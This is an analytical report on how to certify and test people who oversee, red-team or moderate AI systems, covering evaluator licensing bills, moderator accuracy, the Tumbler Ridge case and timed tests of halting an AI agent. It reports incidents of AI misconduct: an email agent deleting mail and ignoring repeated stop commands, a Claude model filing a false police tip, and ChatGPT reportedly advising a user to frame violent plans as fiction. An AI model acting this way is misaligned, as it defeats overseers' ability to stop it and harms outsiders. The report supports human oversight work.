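A holder of one of these certificates has shown some ability to attack networks and software, which is useful where an AI system connects to email, databases or payment tools. The certificate is much weaker evidence that its holder can judge a model's medical advice, notice that the model treats two groups differently, or work out how often a failure recurs. AI-specific credentials have begun to appear, including CompTIA's SecAI+ in 2026, but SecAI+ mainly covers securing AI systems and using AI in security work, with only a small part on attacking models.

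Inventiveness is hard to examine. An exam that uses the same weaknesses for every candidate is fair, but former candidates will soon describe them to new ones. An exam on a fresh system tests inventiveness better, but its scores are harder to compare because one candidate may be luckier than another. A certifying body could reduce the effect of luck by using several fresh systems and asking for a portfolio of confirmed findings from past work. An employer who can't wait for such an exam can ask for the portfolio directly.

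### Vetting outsiders for less restricted models

Security researchers often need a model to help with work that its ordinary safeguards block. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, addresses this. At launch, individuals could verify their identity, companies could request access for a team, and researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to a separate invitation-only programme. Participants still had to follow OpenAI's rules against unauthorised testing.

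Proof of identity gives OpenAI somebody to hold responsible and probably deters some misuse. Good faith is harder to establish. An employer's reference, a record of reporting weaknesses responsibly and monitoring during use are all relevant evidence, but none is conclusive. A skills exam would not establish good faith either, because a capable criminal could pass it. An honest beginner could pass an identity check, so a deployer should not treat admission to such a programme as a sign that someone is a good red-teamer.

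Deeper access also raises concerns about whether the outsider can keep it secure. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed requiring anyone who receives models with weakened safeguards to maintain protections in proportion to the damage a leak could do. Anthropic is also giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates advanced AI. Such arrangements depend on one company's judgement of one evaluator. In 2026 American politicians and AI companies began to argue about whether the state should make that judgement instead.

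### The dispute over licensing evaluators

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI developers to retain an "independent verification organization". These organizations would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce. To apply, they would have to submit a plan covering their methods, their subcontractors and the technical qualifications of their staff, and demonstrate independence from the AI industry.

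The licence could be revoked if, for example, the plan proved misleading or the methods became obsolete. A verifier would also lose it if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Few professional licences depend so directly on later results. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says Congress would also receive a yearly report on the market for verifiers and their independence.

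Anthropic had meanwhile been circulating a different draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the developer as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that they could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

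Safety advocates called this weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI argued that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The developer chooses and pays the evaluator, and without a standard nobody else has grounds to reject a lenient evaluator. Critics also objected to the high bar for blocking a dangerous model, though that had little to do with evaluators' competence. Hashim thought some provisions improved on the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on models that escape containment.

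Supporters of licensing also say it adapts better than detailed rules. King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praises the bill for licensing verifiers without fixing technical standards in law. Fathom welcomed the bill and likes its combination of competing verifiers, a single public standard and the power to revoke licenses.

The best reason for caution is that there may be too few people to license. Anthropic's June framework acknowledged that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that a system of certified assessors will take years to build. It warns that if a federal law displaces state laws before the assessors exist, neither will provide protection. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up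 the office that would run the licensing.

Others object to state approval more generally. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic's chief executive of wanting a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

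Anthropic's June framework proposed published standards for evaluators and "exploring a licensing system". It also suggested that government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that companies could not shop for a lenient one. The company's leaked draft bill left out these safeguards. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs. Cimino said that the draft did not contain everything Anthropic wanted in law, and promised wording to clarify the states' role in setting standards for evaluators.

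The critics are right about incentives, because self-certification gives a reader only what the evaluator would have claimed anyway. The shortage of assessors is a reason to phase a licence in, and the FRONTIER Act partly does so. Its duty to hire a verifier would start up to a year after the government first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. But the sponsors' summary describes no matching delay for the Act's limits on state law, so the gap that the Institute for Security and Technology fears could still open. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier version of the bill the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because it overrode so many state laws.

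Neither text provides for an individual exam. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would review staff qualifications as one part of an organisation's plan, and a separate annual audit would require only "demonstrated competence". A company hiring a red-teamer would still have to test that person itself. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* listed the bill as pending in committee. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

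### Moderators under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, lets users of online platforms complain about moderation decisions, such as the removal of a post. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints under the supervision of "appropriately qualified staff" and forbids them to rely on automated means alone. The Act does not define the phrase or mention a certificate. The requirement covers complaints, so it does not directly apply to the moderator who made the original decision.

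Article 42 adds a reporting duty for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must publish how many people they assign to moderation for each official EU language, those people's qualifications, language expertise, training and support, and indicators of accuracy by language. The AI Act requires less of anyone who deploys a high-risk system, and an employer can keep the evidence of competence private.

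The reports reveal neglect, but they are a poor guide to quality. Reuters reported in November 2023 that X had 2,294 moderators for the EU, TikTok 6,125 and YouTube 16,974. The companies differ in size and in how much they automate, so a reader can't tell from these numbers whose moderators decide better. "Qualifications" can also mean a degree, a background check or two weeks of company training. A buyer of moderation services would learn more from error rates for each language and type of harm, measured on cases the provider didn't choose.

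Legislators wrote the Act with platforms and search engines in mind, and its application to private conversations with a chatbot is less clear.

### Agreement, accuracy and language

Moderation companies often report how frequently two moderators agree. This figure can mislead when violations are rare. Suppose two moderators review the same 100 posts and each removes five, but only one post is on both lists. They agree on 92 posts (the one they both removed and the 91 they both left up), which sounds good. If each had picked five posts at random, they would have agreed on 90.5 on average. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

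κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, so these two moderators hardly share a standard.

Real disagreements can be as large. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2016), Ross, Rist and colleagues asked people to rate German posts about refugees. Agreement on a similar scale was about 0.2 to 0.3. Giving participants a definition of hate speech brought their answers closer to that definition but did not make them agree more with each other. Trained moderators should do better than these participants because they work from longer rules and get corrected, but giving someone the policy is clearly not enough. A credential would need calibration cases, in which candidates make a decision, compare their reasons with an agreed answer and try again.

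High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because everyone may make the same mistake. *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020) discusses Mark Zuckerberg's admission that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. With about three million items to review, that came to about 300,000 mistakes a day. Accuracy here means agreement with the company's own rules as senior reviewers read them, so a moderator can be perfectly accurate while enforcing a bad rule.

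Moderators must understand the dialect and local usage of the region they serve. BSR, a consultancy, reported in 2022 that Meta had removed too much Arabic content during the fighting in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, and that posts may have gone to reviewers who did not understand the dialect. A certificate that lists "Arabic" would not have revealed this problem. Slang, irony and local names for armed groups differ between places that share a written language, so examiners should take test cases from the region where a moderator will work.

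Routine quality checks are least informative about the most serious cases, because those cases are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 contains a credible threat to someone's life, and a supervisor audits 50 of a moderator's decisions each week. The audits will include such a threat about once every 200 weeks, or nearly four years. A moderator could have an excellent record without ever having shown that they can recognise one. The only practical remedy is to include realistic threats in the test, mixed with fiction, jokes and messages from distressed people who mean no harm.

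### Workload and distress

Spence, Bifulco and colleagues (2024) surveyed 213 moderators for *Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being*. More than a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress was higher among those who saw disturbing material more often, and supportive colleagues seemed to help. The survey was taken at one point in time, so it can't establish cause, and the people the job harmed most may already have left.

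Distress matters first because it harms moderators, but its effect on their decisions is less well established. Someone who has seen hundreds of violent descriptions may become quicker to spot a real threat or may stop reacting to any of them, and a wellbeing survey doesn't measure which has happened. Quotas presumably make both outcomes worse by leaving less time for context. Passing a certification test of forty cases on a quiet morning is weak evidence of how well a moderator will decide in the last hour of a shift with several hundred.

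Employers can reduce reviewers' exposure to disturbing material without obviously lowering the quality of their work. In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020), Das, Dang and Lease tested an interface that blurred images and let reviewers reveal only as much as they needed. It reduced the emotional impact without making reviewers slower or less accurate. The participants were online workers in a short experiment, so the result may not hold over months of full-time work. Blurring is less useful for written conversations, since reviewers usually have to read them to judge them.

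### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. The Standard reports that 27 people were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the company's handling of the case in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm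 police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the authorities. Outlets that repeat this detail differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) attributes it to the group of employees, while The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes it to management. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* also attributes it to management and adds that some of the employees wanted to contact the police, but Edelson is a law firm pressing OpenAI over the case.

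Lack of skill is the least convincing explanation because, if the reports are right, at least some employees read the conversations and saw a real danger. The company may still have lacked expertise in assessing threats, since it later brought in mental health and behavioural specialists for difficult cases. Such expertise would have mattered most if the user had disguised the subject. *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a magazine investigation which found that ChatGPT had advised the user to present violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources, and *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the magazine's reporter was still seeking answers from OpenAI in late September. It is therefore hard to know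 how much of this material the reviewers saw.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time, and that it would now refer the same account to the police. This suggests that the policy determined the decision, since the same reviewers with the same evidence would have decided differently under the new criteria. O'Leary knew the outcome when writing this, which makes the referral look more obvious than it was in June 2025. A looser rule also sends police to more people who intended no harm, and OpenAI has said that unannounced visits could distress young users. It has not said how many other accounts would meet the new criteria.

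Authority may also have mattered, depending on which account of the decision is correct. If managers overruled employees who wanted to call the police, better training for those employees would not have changed the decision. They would have needed the power to refer a case themselves, or a route to somebody outside the company's management. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, has called for a national threshold for reporting. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act sets a threshold for hosting services in the EU, which must inform the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. That threshold is lower than "credible and imminent planning".

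Two other failures lay outside the reviewers' task. The attacker had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI had also begun revising its criteria "several months" before the letter, apparently before the attack, but O'Leary does not mention anyone rechecking accounts banned under the old criteria.

The June 2025 file could still help examiners assess moderators. If OpenAI recorded who recommended a referral and why, it has reviewers' judgements of a dangerous case, made before anybody knew the outcome. They could give new candidates the same material, with identifying details removed, alongside similar cases in which nothing happened.

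## How much time a person has to stop an AI system

An emergency intervener works while harm is growing, so even the right decision can come too late. Overseers, red-teamers and content moderators usually have more time, because what they are judging will still be there an hour later. Success in an emergency depends on the person, but also on how soon an alert appears, who has to approve a stop and where the controls are. Before a certifying body can say what candidates must be able to do, it needs to know the time budget, which is the time between the first sign of trouble and the point when harm becomes intolerable.

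### The steps of an emergency stop

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to handle refunds, and the agent starts refunding customers who are owed nothing. The response has seven steps, and each can fail separately.

| Step | Competence it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The fault begins | Predicting what a fault would look like (the monitoring team) | Nobody measures wrongful refunds |
| An alert appears | Setting alert thresholds (the monitoring team) | The alert waits for a daily total |
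| The person notices | Staying reachable and telling this alert from routine messages | The alert is one email among hundreds |
| The person understands | Diagnosing just far enough to choose an action | The person searches for the cause while payments continue |
| The person obtains authority | Knowing which stops they may order alone, and making a short case for the others | The manager is in a meeting |
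| The person acts | Operating the stop control, and a second method if the first fails | The control works only from another computer |
| The person confirms a safe state | Checking evidence that does not come from the agent | The agent reports that it has stopped, but queued payments still go out |

Whoever designs the monitoring is responsible for the first two steps, and even the best intervener can't recover time lost there. In the fourth step, knowledgeable people may be tempted to investigate more than they need to. The employee needs to know that the refunds are wrong and which control stops them, but can find out why they are wrong later. The last step requires some knowledge of the business as well as the software, because halting the agent does not produce a safe state if the bank will still carry out the payments it has already received.

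### The refund example in numbers

The wrongful refunds cost $2,000 a minute and the retailer can tolerate a loss of $20,000, so it has ten minutes from the start of the fault. The alert appears after three minutes, which leaves a time budget of seven. The employee on duty typically takes 60 seconds to notice the alert, 120 to understand it, 60 to get a manager's approval, 20 to operate the stop and 40 to confirm that payments have ended. Together that gives a median response of about five minutes. (Adding up medians is a slight simplification when the times are skewed.)

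Five minutes fits into seven, but half of all responses take longer than the median. Some take much longer, because a forgotten password or an unanswered call can add minutes, while nothing can save more time than the task takes. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, has this lopsided shape. Its spread, σ, is assumed to be 0.4 here, so about two-thirds of responses take between 3.4 and 7.5 minutes. The chance of finishing within the budget is:

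P = Φ(ln(time budget ÷ median) ÷ σ) = Φ(ln(7 ÷ 5) ÷ 0.4) = Φ(0.84) ≈ 80%

Φ gives the share of the standard bell curve below a given value. An employee who typically responds two minutes before the limit would therefore still be too late in one emergency out of five. The next table varies one input at a time.

| Change | Time budget | Median response | Spread | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 min | 5 min | 0.4 | 80% |
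| The employee has authority in advance | 7 min | 4 min | 0.4 | 92% |
| The alert appears a minute earlier | 8 min | 5 min | 0.4 | 88% |
| Responses are more consistent | 7 min | 5 min | 0.2 | 95% |
| Responses are less consistent | 7 min | 5 min | 0.6 | 71% |
| The employee pauses refunds at every alert and investigates afterwards | 7 min | 2 min | 0.4 | Over 99% |

Delegating authority in advance cuts the failure rate from one in five to about one in twelve, even though the employee is no more skilled. A credential earned under one employer's approval rules may therefore be a poor predictor of the same person's chances under another's. Consistency matters as much as speed, since halving the spread in response times helps more than saving a minute.

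The rule in the last row removes both the diagnosis and the request for approval. Its 99% is not a literal estimate, because the curve leaves out rare events such as an empty desk or a broken control. Under this rule, every false alarm also delays legitimate refunds. A retailer can probably tolerate that, but a hospital could not apply the same rule to an automated insulin pump, because stopping the insulin may itself do harm.

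These figures assume that the agent keeps losing money at the same rate. If the rate doubled when the alert appeared, the remaining $14,000 would last three and a half minutes, and the original employee would succeed only 19% of the time. A cap on refunds per minute would make the available time much easier to calculate.

### How nuclear plants validate time-critical actions

Nuclear plants face the same problem with staff who operate valves and pumps by hand. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NUREG-1852* (2007) gives the agency's reviewers criteria for deciding whether a plant may rely on these manual actions during a fire. It covers work outside the main control room that keeps the reactor in a stable condition called hot shutdown.

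The analysis starts with the time available, which runs from the cue for an action to the moment harm occurs if nobody acts. Engineers estimate it from how a plant would respond to a fire. The time required consists of diagnosis time, for examining the indications and deciding to act, and implementation time, for fetching equipment, walking to the right place, doing the work and checking that it had the desired effect. Operators then carry out a timed demonstration of the action, as far as safety permits, and plant staff repeat it periodically.

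A successful demonstration shows only that an action is feasible. By the guide's definition, even an action that succeeds once in three attempts is feasible. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it with a high success rate under somewhat varying conditions. To show reliability, the plant needs more time available for the action than the demonstration took.

The guide gives several reasons for this margin. A demonstration takes place without smoke, water on the floor or people shouting instructions. In a real fire, operators may find a locked door or a stiff handwheel, or may start from the far side of the plant. Crews differ in strength and in how they cope with stress. The margin should also leave time to recover from a first mistake. Someone stopping an AI agent could face similar delays, such as an expired password, a login code sent to a phone in another room or a dashboard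 that slows down under load.

In the refund example, the person needs five minutes and has seven, so the margin is two minutes, or 40% of the time required. Reviewers at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission would probably examine that margin closely. Under the guide, a simple justification should be enough when operators have several hours for a simple action. When they have tens of minutes at most, the analysis should be much more rigorous, and a yes-or-no judgement may not be possible. Seven minutes is well inside that range, which is a reason to estimate the probability of success instead of only checking that the time available exceeds the time required. Nuclear analysts have done something similar, using simulator exercises to plot the chance of a failed diagnosis against the time since the cue.

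The guide also distinguishes preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they detect and locate a fire, from reactive ones, which need a diagnosis first. Pausing refunds at every alert is preventive in this sense. A plant can write such a rule in advance because it has already worked out which equipment a fire in each area could affect. An AI deployer would have to do the same for each kind of alert.

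A related American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, deals with whether a plant may leave an action to an operator or must automate it, according to GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards. It calls for designs that give operators as much time as they have been measured to need in practice, plus a safety margin. The 2019 edition also covers tracking time-critical actions after they have been validated. AI deployers would need to do this too, because a software update that lets an agent work twice as fast can halve the time a person has to stop it, even if the stop procedure stays the same.

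### Distraction and surprise

Research on automated driving has produced hundreds of measurements of how quickly people take over from a machine. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the alert or hazard to the moment the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average of 520 mean takeover times was 2.72 seconds, and the means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

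The slowest result came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, in which drivers had little reason to hurry. Drivers generally took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. A slow response therefore doesn't prove that someone can't respond faster, and an examiner who allows plenty of time will partly measure how much of it candidates choose to use.

The table gives average differences between conditions within the same studies.

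| Condition | Change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, compared with alert and doing no other task | +1.19 s |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s |
| An alert with sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert alone | −1.41 s |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| A takeover that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s |

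The results for closed eyes, type of alert and anticipation each rest on five or fewer studies. The effect of having done a takeover before has better support and matters most for training. Most real emergencies are a first takeover for the person involved, so an employer that drills the same scenario repeatedly, or announces the drill, will record faster times than it should expect in a real emergency. The figures for distraction matter because people who watch a reliable system for hours are likely to pick up their phones.

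Zhang and colleagues' data also allow a rough check on the spread of 0.4 assumed in the refund example. Where studies reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher. In a lognormal distribution, that implies a spread of 0.48, which would lower the employee's chance of success from 80% to 76%. Braking is much simpler than diagnosing a faulty agent, so this shows only that 0.4 is not wildly optimistic. Conditions that slowed people down also tended to make their times more variable.

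Averages are a poor basis for a time limit. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have been much slower than the means, and that collisions are outliers. The meta-analysis also measured how fast drivers took over, not how well they then drove. One earlier review judged less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another suggested that 10 seconds would be enough. Ten seconds is almost four times the average takeover time, so driving researchers have also concluded that people need a large margin.

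A newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that takeover alerts shortened takeover time by 64.7% and head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view, by 14.8%. Zhang and colleagues had found a smaller benefit from alerts, about 0.58 seconds. In the newer analysis, heavier traffic was associated with faster takeovers, but Zhang and colleagues found that traffic slowed drivers by about half a second in the few experiments that compared it with an empty road.

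Nearly all the 2019 data come from simulators, and the drivers were already sitting at the controls of a familiar kind of machine. Remote robotaxi staff, or an employee watching an AI agent that handles refunds, may first have to work out what they are looking at. The direction of each effect probably carries over to these jobs better than the number of seconds does.

### Knight Capital, 2012

On 1 August 2012 the American broker Knight Capital lost control of its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to stock exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, describes what happened. A technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. Obsolete code on that server kept sending orders without registering that exchanges had already filled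 them. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault.

The alert was the first step to fail. Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that named the router and the error before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. A proper alert would have given staff almost an hour and a half to find the fault before trading began.

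Senior staff did notice a large volume of positions building up in an account when the market opened. But their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits that Knight was exceeding and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

The technicians then made the damage worse because they did not understand the fault. They looked for the cause while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the obsolete code there too. The SEC concluded that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such a rule, the technicians could have stopped the losses without diagnosing the fault. They were specialists working on their own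 firm's software, so a harder knowledge exam would probably have helped less than practice in disconnecting a system before looking for the cause.

### The email agent, February 2026

Summer Yue went through the early steps quickly when her OpenClaw agent began deleting her email. In the screenshot described by Willison (2026), she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. She told it not to at 6:01, so she had evidently understood enough to act within about a minute. She told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03.

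The failure was in the action itself. A chat message can stop an agent only if the agent's software acts on it, so her messages depended on the system that was malfunctioning. The control that worked was on the host computer.

An emergency intervener should know in advance which control works independently of the agent and how long it takes to reach. In the refund example, taking five minutes instead of 20 seconds to reach the control would lower the chance of success from 80% to about 21%. An employer can easily test this by asking staff to halt a harmless task from wherever they normally are when an alert arrives, including at home with only a phone.

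### The false police tip, July 2026

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of the cases. Anthropic had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, where it was marked as spam and never forwarded to them. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

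In this case, no alert reached anyone who could respond in time. Submitting a form takes an instant, so a person could have prevented the submission only if the software had held the form for approval. Once the tip was in, a person had only until a detective acted on it to intervene. That might have taken days, but the delay was many times longer. The spam label limited the harm, rather than any intervention.

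Shortening such a delay takes two skills that a person trained only to press a stop button would lack: reviewing an agent's logs for actions that affect outsiders, and knowing whom to tell and how soon.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the cases the company had identified, which include submitting a sensitive form on a real website, had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported earlier. That is a reasonable view of the harm, but the same 81 days could have mattered a great deal if the tip had reached an investigator.

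## Building a timed test of correcting and halting

An employer can check whether staff are fit to intervene by working through a checklist or by watching them intervene. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) places these methods at opposite ends of a range of ways to check compliance with Article 14 of the AI Act.

A checklist turns the article's requirements into items an auditor can tick, such as whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias or whether the system has a stop button. It is quick and cheap, but an organisation can tick every box even if its overseers catch no errors. An auditor could also keep adding items about skills, shift lengths and working conditions, with no obvious point at which to stop.

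In an empirical test, assessors watch overseers monitor a system for a set period and record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. The test provides much better evidence, but it requires people who know how to design experiments. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and someone has to decide whether to repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Assessors may not even know which outputs are wrong when they test for a quality such as fairness, which has several incompatible definitions.

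Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. Summer Yue could have ticked a box for "the agent accepts a stop command" the day before her agent ignored several stop commands. It seems better to use a checklist for facts an auditor can verify by looking, such as whether an overseer's account has permission to suspend the system, and a test for anything the overseer has to do, especially under time pressure. Where mistakes are small and easy to reverse, an employer may reasonably decide that a test isn't worth the money.

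### Choosing the scenarios

Scenarios should come from the job analysis and from incident records, which describe how past faults looked to the staff on duty. In a benefits office, for example, an AI system might propose payments to families. A caseworker approves or corrects each proposal, and a file of approved payments goes to the bank at 4 p.m. The job analysis would produce some scenarios with single wrong proposals that the caseworker must correct, and others with systematic faults that require halting the file. The incident log might include a fault in which the software read annual incomes as monthly ones after the application form changed, and so refused families who qualified. An examiner can use a similar fault in a different field of the form, so that candidates who have read the log still have to work out what is happening.

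Reactor operators in the United States take simulator exams under the *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors*, a 2021 manual from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It recommends that scenarios include early signs of a fault where realistic, such as a small leak that grows or a pump that vibrates before it fails. Examiners learn a lot from how candidates handle a situation that slowly gets worse, whereas operators can do little but watch when a pipe bursts without warning. In the benefits office, the first wrong refusals might appear among the few families who used the new form and become more common as the form spreads. A good caseworker would start looking for a common cause after the third or fourth wrong refusal.

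According to the NRC, a scenario's difficulty depends mostly on how much analysis it requires and how many actions are needed to deal with it. The number of faults is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. Five unrelated errors that each need one click may be easier than a single error with symptoms on three screens.

Each scenario also needs a written criterion that a candidate can clearly fail. The NRC's example of a bad criterion is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump". An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still meet it. "Halt the file if the refusals look wrong" has the same defect, and a better criterion would be "halt the file before 4 p.m., after approving no more than five faulty refusals".

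### Building the replica

Candidates should work on a copy of the system with the same screens, alerts, permissions and devices they have at work. If suspending the payment file normally takes a code from a colleague, it should take one in the exam too. Giving every candidate administrator rights would let them do things in the exam that they can't do at work. The copy must have no connection to the real bank, and its data should be fictional but as untidy as real data, with half-completed forms and unusual families.

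The examiner can fill the replica with recorded outputs or run a live model. Recorded outputs are better for testing whether candidates spot and correct wrong outputs, because they are the same for every candidate and the assessors know in advance which are wrong. A live model in a closed environment is better for testing whether candidates can halt it, because it can respond convincingly when someone tries to correct or stop it, which a recording can't do. However, a live model may behave differently from one candidate to the next and make mistakes nobody planned.

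Someone should try out every scenario before the exam to find out how long it takes and whether the fault is visible. The NRC discourages using a candidate's supervisors or coworkers for this, because they could give the scenario away.

### Mixing faults with normal running

Most of what candidates see should be correct, because people miss rare faults more often than common ones. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, somewhat like X-rays of luggage. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Someone who keeps finding nothing learns to stop looking sooner and to answer "no" more readily. Later experiments suggested that most of the effect came from people needing more evidence before saying "yes", with little loss in their ability to tell targets from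 other objects. In simple laboratory searches, some of the misses were hasty key presses that people could correct if given the chance, but rare targets were still hard to find in more realistic baggage images.

An exam in which every second output is wrong will therefore make candidates look better than they are. But a realistic fault rate makes the exam long. If the benefits system gets 2% of its proposals wrong, an examiner needs 1,000 proposals to show a candidate 20 errors. At 30 seconds per proposal, that takes more than eight hours.

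Airports test screeners while they work. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, or shows an image of a bag that doesn't exist. The screener doesn't know which threats are artificial and has to react to all of them. After the screener decides, a message reveals the artificial threat, and the screener can check the real bag without it. Supervisors get a record of hits and misses under normal working conditions, and the extra threats make screeners less used to finding nothing. But screeners can learn to recognise the pictures if the library is small, and the record shows only whether they raised the alarm, not how well they would handle a real bomb.

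An employer could do the same with AI outputs. If an overseer handles 200 cases a day and one in a hundred contains an injected fault, the overseer would see 20 injected faults in ten working days. That is still a small sample, so if the overseer caught 14, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%.

*Companies developing compliance with requirements* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA), recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs. Deployers would use it before the system goes live and in training, and analyse how staff respond. AESIA wants the mode to work only in test environments, with realistic data and cases, because in production it could cause a real error.

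In one of the guide's examples, a system that manages an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the correct dose. In another, the system proposes an amount of aid that doesn't fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to do the same. Both examples require staff to correct the output as well as reject it. This is a useful standard because rejecting a bad dose doesn't help the patient if the doctor then enters another bad one. But AESIA gives no time limits, fault rates or pass marks, and neither example tests whether staff leave correct outputs alone.

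AESIA's restriction makes sense for an insulin pump but is harder to justify where software can reliably intercept the false output, as it does at airports. The drawback of a separate test environment is that everyone in it knows they are taking a test. A benefits office could inject faults during real work if no injected proposal could enter the payment file, the software revealed each one as soon as the caseworker decided, and the real application then went through as usual. If the office can't guarantee all three conditions, it should keep to the test environment.

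### Hiding the timing

Candidates will expect faults in an exam, but they should not know what will go wrong or when. Evidence for this comes from a 2013 study in which Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and the pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator. When emergencies matched the ones pilots practise in training, all 18 responded correctly, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven said this was because routine drills never give pilots practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms.

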